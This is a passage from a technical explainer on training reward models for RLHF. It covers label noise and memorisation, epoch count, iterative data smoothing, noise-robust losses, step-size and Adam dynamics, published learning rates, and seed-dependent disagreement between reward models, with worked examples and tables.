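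Length and compliance followed a similar pattern. The reward models tended to favour longer responses and responses that did what the user asked, and they had to memorise pairs in which the user preferred a short answer or a refusal. This memorisation did not carry over to new pairs, where the models went back to favouring length and compliance. A reward model can therefore have a low training loss and still be biased towards length when it scores new responses.

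### How much random noise can training tolerate?

Some noisy datasets can still be useful despite memorisation. Afsharrad and colleagues used labels with seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and corrupted between 25% and 100% of them. When they replaced 25% of the labels with random grades, the model performed as well as one trained on clean data, and at 50% it still learned something useful.

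Replacing a label at random is a milder change than flipping it. If the new grade can be any of the seven, three grades still favour the same response, one is a tie, and three favour the other response. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses only about 11% of the preferences, and replacing 50% about 21%. Yang and colleagues' test, which flipped 25% of the labels, was harsher than either. The difference is greatest at 100%, where random replacement destroys all the information but flipping would leave a perfectly consistent preference for the worse response.

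Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one grade. Even when they did this to every label, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean data. A shift of one grade can turn "slightly better" into a tie but cannot reverse a preference. The learned thresholds can also adjust to a consistent shift. Neither experiment concentrated the errors on hard pairs, where noise can reverse the ranking.

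### Is one epoch the right amount of training?

Zhu and colleagues give a simplified explanation of why the usual single epoch of training works. Suppose again that each response has its own score and that all the scores start equal, so every comparison has a prediction error of one half. After one gradient step on the summed loss, the score of response $a$ is

$$r(a)=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big(n_+(a)-n_-(a)\big),$$

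where $n_+(a)$ and $n_-(a)$ are its numbers of wins and losses.

In the three-response example, suppose the single label wrongly favours C. A then has 461 more wins than losses, B has 462 more losses than wins, and C has one more win than losses. With a step size that puts A one point above B, the scores are 0.50 for A, −0.50 for B and almost 0 for C. A stays above C despite the wrong label because one comparison can move a score only slightly. Early stopping therefore gives little weight to labels on rarely compared responses, whether those labels are right or wrong.

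This makes the scores cautious but not necessarily accurate. C now scores half a point more than B, although they are equally good. An excellent response that won its only comparison would score far below a mediocre one that won 550 out of 1,000. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that one step can leave the scores far from the true rewards. An epoch consists of many steps, so the theorem is only a rough guide to real training.

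Several experiments support stopping after about one epoch. Verhoeven and colleagues got their best validation accuracy after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY. After three epochs, it had fallen to 63% and 69%. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, which is a sign of memorisation. During the first epoch, every pair is new to the model, so the loss on each batch is much like a held-out loss. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on the answers. NVIDIA also found one epoch best for the reward model behind Nemotron-Cascade, its family of reasoning models. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF prompts, models trained with the plain loss began to overfit after one or two epochs.

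Other researchers have recently trained reward models for longer. Afsharrad and colleagues ran eight epochs but kept the saved copy with the highest validation accuracy. Pan and colleagues allowed up to 600 epochs for small networks on top of frozen hidden states, but stopped after 30 epochs without improvement. Both groups used held-out data to choose which version to use, so these long runs do not show that memorising the training set is harmless.

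One epoch is a sensible default when a developer cannot monitor the run closely, but the number of epochs does not fully measure how much a model has been trained. In the equation for the margin, only the product of step size and number of steps matters, so two epochs at half the step size would move the margin as far as one epoch at the full step size. An epoch also contains more updates when the dataset is larger.

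Held-out results are a better guide, provided they include loss as well as accuracy. When the single label in the table is right, accuracy on that pair stays perfect while the expected loss rises from 0.59 to 1.42. Zhu and colleagues saw a milder version of this on a dataset of Reddit summaries, where the plain reward model's test accuracy hardly fell. Reward models trained with their method and with the plain loss differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the policies trained on them differed significantly in gold reward.

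### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Each label starts at 1 for the response the labeller chose. After every epoch, the algorithm replaces it with a mixture of its old value and the reward model's current prediction:

$$y_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,y_t+\beta\,\sigma(m_t).$$

Here $m_t$ is the pair's margin after the epoch, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, sets how fast the labels change. The next epoch trains on the new labels. With a soft label $y$, the prediction error becomes $y-\sigma(m)$, so training stops widening the margin once the prediction matches the label.

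In their neural network experiments, Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.7. Suppose a labeller chose a response by mistake, and the reward model, having learned from many other pairs, gives that choice a probability of 0.4 after each epoch. The label falls from 1 to 0.58 after one epoch and to 0.45 after two, so it now slightly favours the other response. The algorithm would also lower a correct label if the reward model was wrong about the pair, which is most likely when the pair is hard. Zhu and colleagues note that bad intermediate labels can harm the model, so at the end of each epoch they restored the version with the lowest validation loss so far.

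For the method to work, the developer must choose $\beta$ so that the labels change more slowly than the score gaps of common pairs and faster than those of rare pairs. In the simplified setting, the score gap for a frequently compared pair changes quickly and fits the data before the labels have moved much. The gap for a rarely compared pair hardly changes, so the prediction stays near 0.5 and the label drifts towards 0.5 before the pair can have much influence.

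Training with iterative data smoothing also has to stop in time. Zhu and colleagues proved that it converges only when all the scores are equal and all the labels are 0.5, at which point the reward model has lost everything it learned. They also tried a version that weights each pair by the model's confidence in its label. This version can converge to the true rewards, but it overfitted and performed worse in practice, so an algorithm's convergence point is a poor guide to its performance in a run of normal length.

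In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They drew labels at random from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy in the same way as in the three-response example. They then trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. With iterative data smoothing, the test loss fell and then levelled off, while models trained with the plain loss overfitted. They took the best version of the reward model from each run and trained a small policy on its scores. The policy's gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the plain reward model, but continued to rise with the one trained using iterative data smoothing.

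These labels contained only random error. If labellers make the same mistake, the reward model will learn it from many pairs, and smoothing would then pull the correct labels towards the mistake. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the data may also cause overfitting and overoptimisation.

### Losses designed for noisy labels

Another approach keeps the labels and changes the loss. Let $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ be the plain loss, and suppose that every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Forward correction builds the possibility of a flip into the predicted probability:

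$$\ell_{\text{forward}}(m)=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, no label can cost more than $-\log 0.1$, or 2.3, so the reward model has little to gain from fitting one that it strongly contradicts. An alternative is the unbiased correction:

$$\ell_{\text{unbiased}}(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

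A loss can be corrected for label noise so that, averaged over random label flips, it equals the loss on clean labels. But on a pair with a single label, the corrected loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the reward margin grows, so it makes inflated margins worse.

Label smoothing changes the sign of the second term, giving $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$. This loss is lowest at a margin of $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, or 2.2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so minimising it does not push margins higher than that. However, it does not recover the clean loss.

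A loss is symmetric if $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is constant, as it is for $\sigma(-m)$. Flipping labels at random with probability $\varepsilon$ then multiplies the expected loss by $1-2\varepsilon$ and adds a constant, which does not change the best solution. The developer does not need to know the error rate, only that it is below one half and the same for every pair. However, a model trained with a symmetric loss does not learn how strong a preference is. If 73% of people prefer a response, the expected loss keeps falling as that response's margin grows to infinity, even with unlimited data.

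The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a pair's margin upwards at an error rate of 10%. For the plain loss, the strength of the push is the prediction error.

| Loss | Margin −4 | Margin −1 | Margin 0 | Margin +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Forward correction | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Label smoothing | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
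| Symmetric, $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Forward correction and the symmetric loss give little weight to a label when the model strongly predicts the opposite. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the model is wrong, it will be slow to correct its mistake. None of these losses accounts for differences in label reliability between pairs.

Graded labels are one way to do this. For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues included a method that gives the strongest preferences a soft label of 0.95 and the weakest 0.65, which correspond to margins of 2.9 and 0.6. Of the six methods they trained on HelpSteer2, it had the lowest average RewardBench score with two of the three base models and the highest with the third.

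Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, tries to identify unreliable labels by comparing each label with the reward model's predictions for responses of similar meaning. It leaves out a fixed share of the examples, those that fit worst. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the clean labels that the scores explained. The best share to leave out was close to the true error rate, which a developer would have to estimate.

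| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Forward correction helped a little, and SelectiveRM had the highest $R^2$ of the methods tested. Policies trained on its scores also improved. The safety score of a 7-billion-parameter policy on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745. However, the reward models in the main comparison were small networks that labelled single responses, using frozen hidden states from an existing reward model. The gains may differ when a whole network trains on preference pairs.

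SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the labels on similar responses. This is reasonable when labels are flipped at random. However, if most labellers prefer convincing but flawed proofs, the correct labels are outliers, and the method would tend to discard them. The developer then needs more reliable labels, for example from experts who can check the proofs.

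## How does the step size affect what the reward model learns?

Even with reliable labels, the trained reward model's scores depend on the step size. If it is too small, training ends before the model has learned the finer distinctions between responses. If it is too large, the scores jump with each new batch, and above a certain limit training becomes unstable.

### A model with one parameter

The simplest case is a model with one parameter and a loss shaped like a parabola. The curvature $c$ is the rate at which the slope increases with distance from the lowest point. Each batch gives the true slope plus a random error $\xi$ with variance $s^2$, which is the gradient noise. If $e_t$ is the parameter's distance from its best value after $t$ steps, then

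$$e_{t+1}=(1-\eta c)\,e_t-\eta\,\xi_t.$$

Without noise, the distance to the lowest point shrinks only if $1-\eta c$ lies between −1 and 1, so the step size $\eta$ must be below $2/c$. Above that limit, every step jumps over the lowest point and lands farther away on the other side.

Noise keeps the parameter moving even when the step size is stable. Each step multiplies the variance of $e$ by $(1-\eta c)^2$ and adds $\eta^2s^2$. These two effects balance when the variance is

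$$V=\frac{\eta s^2}{c\,(2-\eta c)}.$$

With $c$ and $s$ both equal to 1, the variance is 0.05 at a step size of 0.1, 1 at a step size of 1, and 19 at a step size of 1.9. A step size of 1.9 is still below the limit of 2, but it would leave the parameter about four units from its best value on a typical step.

### Steep and flat directions

A reward model has a different curvature in each direction of its parameter space. If only the scalar head trains, one preference pair contributes a curvature of

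$$c=\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\|h^+-h^-\|^2$$

along the line between its two hidden states. Pairs that are far apart therefore create steep directions, and pairs that are close together create flat ones.

If the better response in a pair at distance 10 wins 73% of a large number of comparisons, the correct margin is 1. At that margin, the curvature is about 20 and the limit on the step size is 0.10. At a step size of 0.2, a margin that starts at 0 moves to 4.6, then −0.6, 6.8 and 1.4. The margin stays bounded because the prediction error is never larger than 1. A run with too large a step size may therefore finish without an obvious failure and still produce erratic scores.

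For a pair at distance 1 with the same preference, the step size limit is about 10, and a step size of 0.1 closes only 2% of the remaining gap at each step. Correcting the misranked near pair from the earlier example in one update would take a step size of about 0.8, eight times the limit for the far pair.

The labels also determine the gradient noise. If 73% of labels favour one response, a single label has variance $0.73\times0.27$, and the variance of the gradient noise equals the curvature above. At a step size of 0.01, updating on one label at a time would make the far pair's margin fluctuate around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the model would sometimes rank the pair wrongly. Averaging 64 labels per update would reduce the standard deviation to 0.09.

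The next table shows a steep direction with curvature 10 and a flat one with curvature 0.01 over 1,450 updates, about as many as in Huang and colleagues' summarisation run. The noise variance again equals the curvature.

| Step size | Initial error left in the flat direction | Noise variance in the steep direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 86% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 0.1 |
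| 0.19 | 6% | 1.9 |

No single step size works well in both the steep and the flat direction. The flat direction may be the more important one, since two programs that differ by one letter have similar hidden states. More passes through the data would reduce the error in the flat direction, but would also increase the risk that the network memorises labels.

### When the target moves

So far the best value of the parameter has stayed still. Suppose that it moves by $v$ at every step. The parameter then follows at a distance of $v/(\eta c)$, the lag. For small step sizes, the average squared error is approximately

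$$\frac{v^2}{\eta^2c^2}+\frac{\eta s^2}{2c},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \eta^*=\left(\frac{4v^2}{c\,s^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $c$ and $s$ equal to 1 and $v$ equal to 0.01, the best step size is about 0.07.

| Step size | Lag | Squared lag | Noise variance | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.333 | 0.334 |

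With the smallest step size, the parameter has almost no noise but is always 100 steps behind the target. With the largest, it follows the target closely but picks up the noise from each batch. A rough estimate of the drift is enough to choose a step size, since the cube root means that a target moving ten times as fast needs a step size only 4.6 times as large.

Drift matters most when developers keep collecting comparisons of responses from a changing policy, which has its own step size for them to choose. A mild form occurs even on a fixed dataset, because the hidden states change as the backbone trains, and so the best parameters for the head change too.

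### Batch size and schedules

A batch of $B$ independent pairs divides the noise variance by $B$. For small steps, doubling both the batch and the step size leaves the final noise unchanged. It also leaves the lag unchanged if the target moves a fixed amount per labelled pair, since each update covers twice as many pairs. A larger batch therefore allows more parallel computation but doesn't extract more information from the same labels. Doubling both fails once the step size approaches $2/c$, because a larger batch does not raise that limit.

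Pan and colleagues found that SelectiveRM improved on three datasets as the batch grew from 64 to about 512, then levelled off. Their method compares each label with others in the same batch, so it needs a batch that represents the data well. The result does not show that plain Bradley–Terry training needs batches of that size.

Many trainers begin with a warm-up, which raises the step size from near zero over the first updates. This makes sense for a reward model with a new head because its margins start near 0, where the curvature factor $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ is at its maximum of 0.25, and because Adam's running averages are initially based on only a few batches. Later, wider margins reduce the curvature, but the growing distances between hidden states that Hong and colleagues measured increase it. The stability limit could therefore move either way during a run.

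Trainers also often reduce the step size towards the end of training, which is called decay. Suppose the single parameter starts 10 units from a fixed target, with $c=s=1$, and training runs for 200 steps. A constant step size of 0.1 gives a final average squared error of 0.053, nearly all of it from noise. A constant step size of 0.01 gives 1.8, because the parameter has not yet reached the target. Using 0.1 for the first 100 steps and 0.01 for the rest gives 0.011.

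Iterate averaging, which averages the parameters from many steps, reduces noise without a smaller step size. In the same example, with a constant step size of 0.1, the mean of the last 100 parameter values has a squared error of 0.009. If the target moves, though, many of the averaged values are out of date. When the target moves by 0.01 per step, the average has a squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.063 for the latest parameter value.

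Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, analysed this problem for any convex loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. Their bounds for averaged iterates split the error into parts due to the starting point, gradient noise and drift. They found that decaying the step size helps significantly when drift is low relative to noise. In the example with drift, this would mean starting with larger steps, lowering the step size to about 0.07 and holding it there. Decaying further to 0.01 would make the steps too small to keep up with the target.

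A reward model's loss is not convex, so these results only suggest what to try. If a run moves from one valley of the loss to another, the average of its parameters over training steps can have a higher loss than either valley.

### A convergence theorem for reward learning

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give a convergence guarantee for the Bradley–Terry loss. Their reward is $r=\omega\cdot\varphi(x,y)$, where the features $\varphi$ stay fixed and have length at most 1, which is like training only the head of a reward model. Each update uses the gradient over all $n$ pairs. If the parameter vector $\omega$ is then longer than a chosen bound $F$, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point (projection).

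With a step size of $e^{-2F}$, the theorem states that

$$\|\omega_t-\omega^*\|_\Sigma^2\le O\Big(\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^t\Big).$$

Here $\omega^*$ is the best fit to the training labels. The left side is the average squared difference between the current margins on the training pairs and the margins of $\omega^*$.

The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. In the form used here, it requires a constant $C>0$ such that

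$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2\ge C\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The condition rules out flat places where the loss is still high. If the curvature is at most $H$ everywhere, a step of size $1/H$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2/(2H)$. Together with the condition, this means that each step removes at least a fraction $C/H$ of the remaining excess loss.

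The theorem is a poor guide to choosing a step size because its value, $e^{-2F}$, is smaller than necessary. It is 0.14 when $F=1$ and 0.00005 when $F=5$. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 are at most 2 apart, so the curvature of this loss never exceeds $0.25\times2^2=1$, and a step size of 1 is safe for any $F$.

The stated rate also omits a large constant. With $F=1$ and every pair of features at least 1 apart, the proof's constants guarantee only that each step removes at least about $0.00015/n$ of the excess loss. At that rate, reaching a given loss would take about 6,800 times as many steps as the factor $1-1/n$ would give.

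The proof of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition has a more serious problem. It adds up the squared sizes of the individual pairs' gradients as if those gradients could not cancel, and so concludes that the total gradient is nonzero everywhere. But if one pair has two opposite labels, which is common in real preference data, their gradients cancel exactly at $\omega=0$, where the loss is lowest.

A similar guarantee probably holds when the best fit lies inside the allowed region, because the Bradley–Terry loss has positive curvature at any finite margin. The speed would then depend on both the number of pairs and the flattest direction they cover, as in the table of steep and flat directions.

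Fine-tuned reward models depart from the theorem in several other ways. Their features change during training, and trainers use Adam on small batches and don't normally project the parameters back into a ball. Nika and colleagues also assume that some allowed $\omega$ reproduces the true reward exactly. When the best linear reward can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, their bound on the policy's shortfall gains a $2\epsilon$ term, which more data does not remove. Even with a perfect linear model, the theorem describes only how fast training reaches the best fit to the labels. No choice of step size removes the separate error from having a limited number of labels.

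### Can the step size change which solution training finds?

In the linear problem, every suitable step size leads to the same margins on the training pairs if training runs long enough. A neural network has many solutions that fit the training pairs about equally well, and they can score new responses differently. The step size $\eta$ can affect which solution training reaches, because gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 for a step size of 0.1.

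The sharpness of a minimum is its curvature. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) questions the popular view that large steps and noisy batches lead training to flatter minima, which then generalise better. It presents a simplified network in which solutions with the same minimal loss range from fairly flat to arbitrarily sharp. In this network, stochastic gradient descent always selects one particular sharpness, which depends on the inputs, the function to be learned, the network's depth and the label noise. If reward models behave similarly, cleaning the labels could change how sharp a solution the same training settings produce.

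*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on models that generate images, uses "sharpness" differently, to mean how abruptly the reward changes when an image changes slightly. Sharper rewards were associated with lower human preference, and using gradients from a smoothed reward model improved the generated images. However, most of the evaluation relied on other models' scores, and the human study had only 17 evaluators.

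*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) links flat optima in the policy's parameters to smaller reward-model errors. The proof assumes, among other things, that the policy draws its outputs from a normal distribution with fixed spread.

Both papers concern how a policy uses an existing reward model. No one seems to have published a measurement of sharpness in the training loss of a text reward model, so it is unknown whether a larger step size gives such models flatter solutions, or whether flatter solutions would score new responses more accurately.

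### How Adam changes the picture

The limit of $2/c$ applies to plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by ten barely changes the update. Each parameter usually moves by at most about the learning rate in one step. Stability then depends on the curvature after this rescaling, and Adam's averaging of past gradients changes the exact limit.

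Adam also changes how the learning rate should grow with the batch size. Late in training the gradients are mostly noise, with a typical size of $s/\sqrt{B}$. Adam divides the gradients by this size, which makes the effective step size $\eta\sqrt{B}/s$, so a larger batch already produces larger steps. Substituting this into the formula for small steps gives a final noise variance of $\eta s/(2c\sqrt{B})$. With four times the batch size, doubling the learning rate therefore keeps the noise the same, whereas plain gradient descent would allow four times the learning rate.

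Larger models tend to need smaller learning rates. One explanation is that Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the size of its gradient. Suppose each entry of the head moves by 0.00001 in the direction that raises a pair's margin, and the pair's two hidden states differ by 1 in every entry. The margin then rises by 0.01 if the head has 1,000 entries and by 0.08 if it has 8,000, so the same learning rate changes a wider network's scores more.

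### Published learning rates

The table lists settings that developers have published for reward models trained with Adam or AdamW, a close variant. "Recipe" means that they gave no results for other rates. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge whether behaviour suits a particular culture. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes reward models trained on ratings of five qualities, with a squared-error loss in place of the Bradley–Terry loss. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the 72-billion-parameter model to train NVIDIA's reasoning models.

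| Source | Parameters | Learning rate | Pairs per batch | Choice of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 32 | Recipe |
| Yuan and colleagues | 4 billion | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 32 | Recipe |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | $1\times10^{-5}$ | – | Better of two |
| Huang and colleagues | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | $3\times10^{-6}$ at the start | 64 | Recipe |
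| *HelpSteer2* | 70 billion | $2\times10^{-6}$ | – | Best of five |
| Wang and colleagues | 72 billion | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 256 | Recipe |
| *HelpSteer2* | 340 billion | $7\times10^{-7}$ | – | Best of five |

The learning rates generally fall as the models grow, but the projects also used different data, base models and losses. Huang and colleagues used the same low rate at all three of their model sizes. The best evidence for an effect of size comes from *HelpSteer2*, which searched rates from $1\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for the 70-billion-parameter model and from $1\times10^{-7}$ to $9\times10^{-7}$ for the larger one. The best rate fell between these limits in both cases, although the two base models came from different families.

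How far a model can move also depends on the number of updates, not just the learning rate. Wang and colleagues trained on 82,000 pairs for one epoch, or about 320 updates. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, Adam could move a parameter by roughly 0.0006 over that run. Yuan and colleagues kept at most eight pairs for each of 3,521 scenarios and trained for two epochs, which allows up to 1,760 updates. Their 4-billion-parameter model used a learning rate only five times as high, but each parameter could move by as much as 0.018, up to 27 times as far.

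How far training moves the weights can change which of two starting models looks better. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary language model with a version that had already trained on 15 million preference examples. Reward models built on the second version did better early in training, but those built on the ordinary model finished slightly ahead on RewardBench, with 95.2% against 94.1%. With a much lower learning rate, the run might have ended while the reward models built on the second version were still ahead.

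### What the sweeps found

In preliminary sweeps, which train the same model several times with different settings, Aouad and colleagues found that reward-model training worked at learning rates from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$, a twentyfold range. They then trained pilots on 75,000 comparisons at $2\times10^{-6}$ and $1\times10^{-5}$, and the higher rate had the lower validation loss every time. The validation set contained only 512 comparisons from 64 prompts, so the agreement between pilots is more convincing than any one result. They used a constant rate with no warm-up. *HelpSteer2* also used a constant rate, after 10 warm-up steps, so both projects got a working reward model without decaying the rate.

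The broadest sweep is in *ResponseRank* (2025), which introduces a method for learning how strong each preference is. The sweep varied the learning rate, number of epochs, warm-up, weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero), limits on gradient size, and the number of small batches combined into each update. The learning rate and number of epochs were among the settings that mattered most, which fits the idea that the total amount the parameters move is important. Both the plain Bradley–Terry loss and the new method performed reasonably over a range of values.

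*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to RewardBench, tried learning rates of $1\times10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$ with one, two and three epochs, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model. Varying both settings is useful because a low rate may need more epochs. The paper then used the best combination for selected 70-billion-parameter models. If larger models need lower rates, reusing these settings could understate how well they can perform.

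*RLBFF* (2025), on training with yes-or-no feedback, searched a narrower range, choosing among learning rates of $1\times10^{-6}$, $2\times10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$ for each reward model, with 128 responses per batch. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias in RLHF, used a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ with batches of 2 and combined two batches per update. Its reward models lost little evaluation accuracy even after five epochs, so a high learning rate and small batches do not always cause visible overfitting.

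The measure used to choose the step size also matters, because a reward model can have high accuracy even when its margins are too wide. Aouad and colleagues compared validation loss, while *ResponseRank* tuned its settings manually against RewardBench 2, which tests whether the reward model picks the right response.

Neither measure tests the policy. Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best policy. A developer could start from a published learning rate for a model of similar size, try rates about a third and three times as large, and compare held-out loss. Training a small policy on each of the two best reward models would then show whether the difference matters in use.

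## Why do reward models trained on the same data disagree?

Reward models trained on the same preference pairs, with the same step size and number of epochs, can still score new responses differently if their random seeds differ. The seed sets the starting values of the scalar head and the order of the batches. Both can affect the scores because the training pairs only partly determine how a model should score other responses.

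### When the problem is convex

If only the scalar head trains and the hidden states stay fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the head's parameters $w$. With $d=h^+-h^-$, the matrix of second derivatives for one pair is

$$\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,d\,d^\top.$$

This matrix is positive semidefinite, and so is a sum of such matrices over many pairs. The loss is therefore convex, and any two heads that reach its minimum give every training pair the same margin.

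Reward models trained on the same data can still disagree about pairs outside it. Each step of plain gradient descent moves $w$ along the directions $d$ in the batch, so any part of $w$ at right angles to every $d$ in the training data keeps its random starting value. A large dataset may leave few directions out completely, but the loss will be so flat along some of them that a run of normal length hardly moves $w$ in those directions.

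### Why fine-tuning the whole network is not convex

When the backbone is trained too, the loss is not convex, because parameters in different layers multiply each other. A simple example is the score $abx$, where $b$ stands for the backbone, $a$ for the head and $x$ for a feature of the response. If the chosen response has one more unit of $x$ than the rejected one, the margin is $ab$. Setting both parameters to 2 gives a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.02, and so does setting both to −2. Halfway between these solutions, both parameters are 0 and the loss is 0.69, whereas a convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

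The gradient is also zero at that midpoint, so a run that started exactly there would never leave. In practice, getting stuck seems to be a minor problem, because repeated runs usually reach almost the same accuracy. The larger problem is that many parameter settings make similar predictions on the training data but may disagree on new inputs, as Gleave and Irving (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*.

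### Two features that always occur together

Suppose in every training pair one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and labellers choose it 90% of the time. The reward model scores a response as $u_1$ times its accuracy plus $u_2$ times its length. The best fit is a difference of about 2.2 between the two scores, so any two weights that add up to that number fit the data equally well.

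The starting point then determines the relative sizes of the two weights. In a linear model, both weights get the same gradient and rise by the same amount. In a simple two-layer model, each weight is the product of two equal parameters, $u_j=c_j^2$. The gradient for $c_j$ is proportional to $c_j$, so both weights grow by the same factor, and a small initial gap between them becomes a large one.

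The last column of the table gives the implied chance that people prefer a response that is one unit more accurate but one unit shorter, a case where the two features no longer go together.

| Model | Starting weights (accuracy, length) | Final weights | Chance for the accurate, shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01, 0.03 | 1.09, 1.11 | 50% |
| Two-layer | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.55, 1.65 | 25% |
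| Two-layer | 0.03, 0.01 | 1.65, 0.55 | 75% |

All three models have the same loss on the training pairs and on any held-out pairs of the same kind. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure gives reliable results on familiar data but variable results elsewhere. Adding comparisons between short accurate responses and long inaccurate ones would help, but adding more pairs of the same kind would not.

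### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured underspecification in real reward models. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models with five more seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue, and judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. (For the last task the models learned from labels on single examples instead of preference pairs.)

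The table gives their mean accuracy on held-out data in per cent, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

Reward models from different pretraining seeds had matching accuracy, but when two of them each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. This held at every model size, for both summaries and dialogue. Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time, so the reward models agreed far more often than chance, but much less often than their matching accuracy suggests.

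Choosing different responses would be harmless if the top few were equally good. To check this, Eisenstein and colleagues had the other reward models score each model's top-ranked response. Models from a different pretraining seed scored it significantly lower than the model that chose it did. Models from the same pretraining seed scored it higher than those from a different seed, which suggests that they had learned some of the same errors in pretraining. The gap did not disappear in the larger models.

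Reward models disagreed more as a policy was trained against one of them. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training because the policy adapted to the particular reward model that trained it. The correlation fell especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

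### Ten heads on one network

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) measured how much ten reward models' scores varied for the same response from RewardBench. Although the paper describes the models as independently trained, they are scalar heads on a single network. Banerjee and colleagues first fine-tuned gemma-2b-it with one head, then froze the backbone, added nine more heads and trained all ten for half an epoch. Training heads on a frozen backbone is the convex case, so separate local minima cannot explain the disagreement.

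The table shows the variance across the ten heads, with scores on a 1 to 20 scale. The first numeric column is for the preferred response's score, and the other two are for the margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

| Category | Score: mean variance | Margin: mean variance | Margin: median variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
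| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 means that the heads' scores typically differ from their average by about 2 points. Much of this disagreement is harmless, because adding a constant to all of a head's scores doesn't change its Bradley–Terry loss. The margin removes these constants, and its variance is much smaller but not zero, so constant offsets explain only part of the disagreement.

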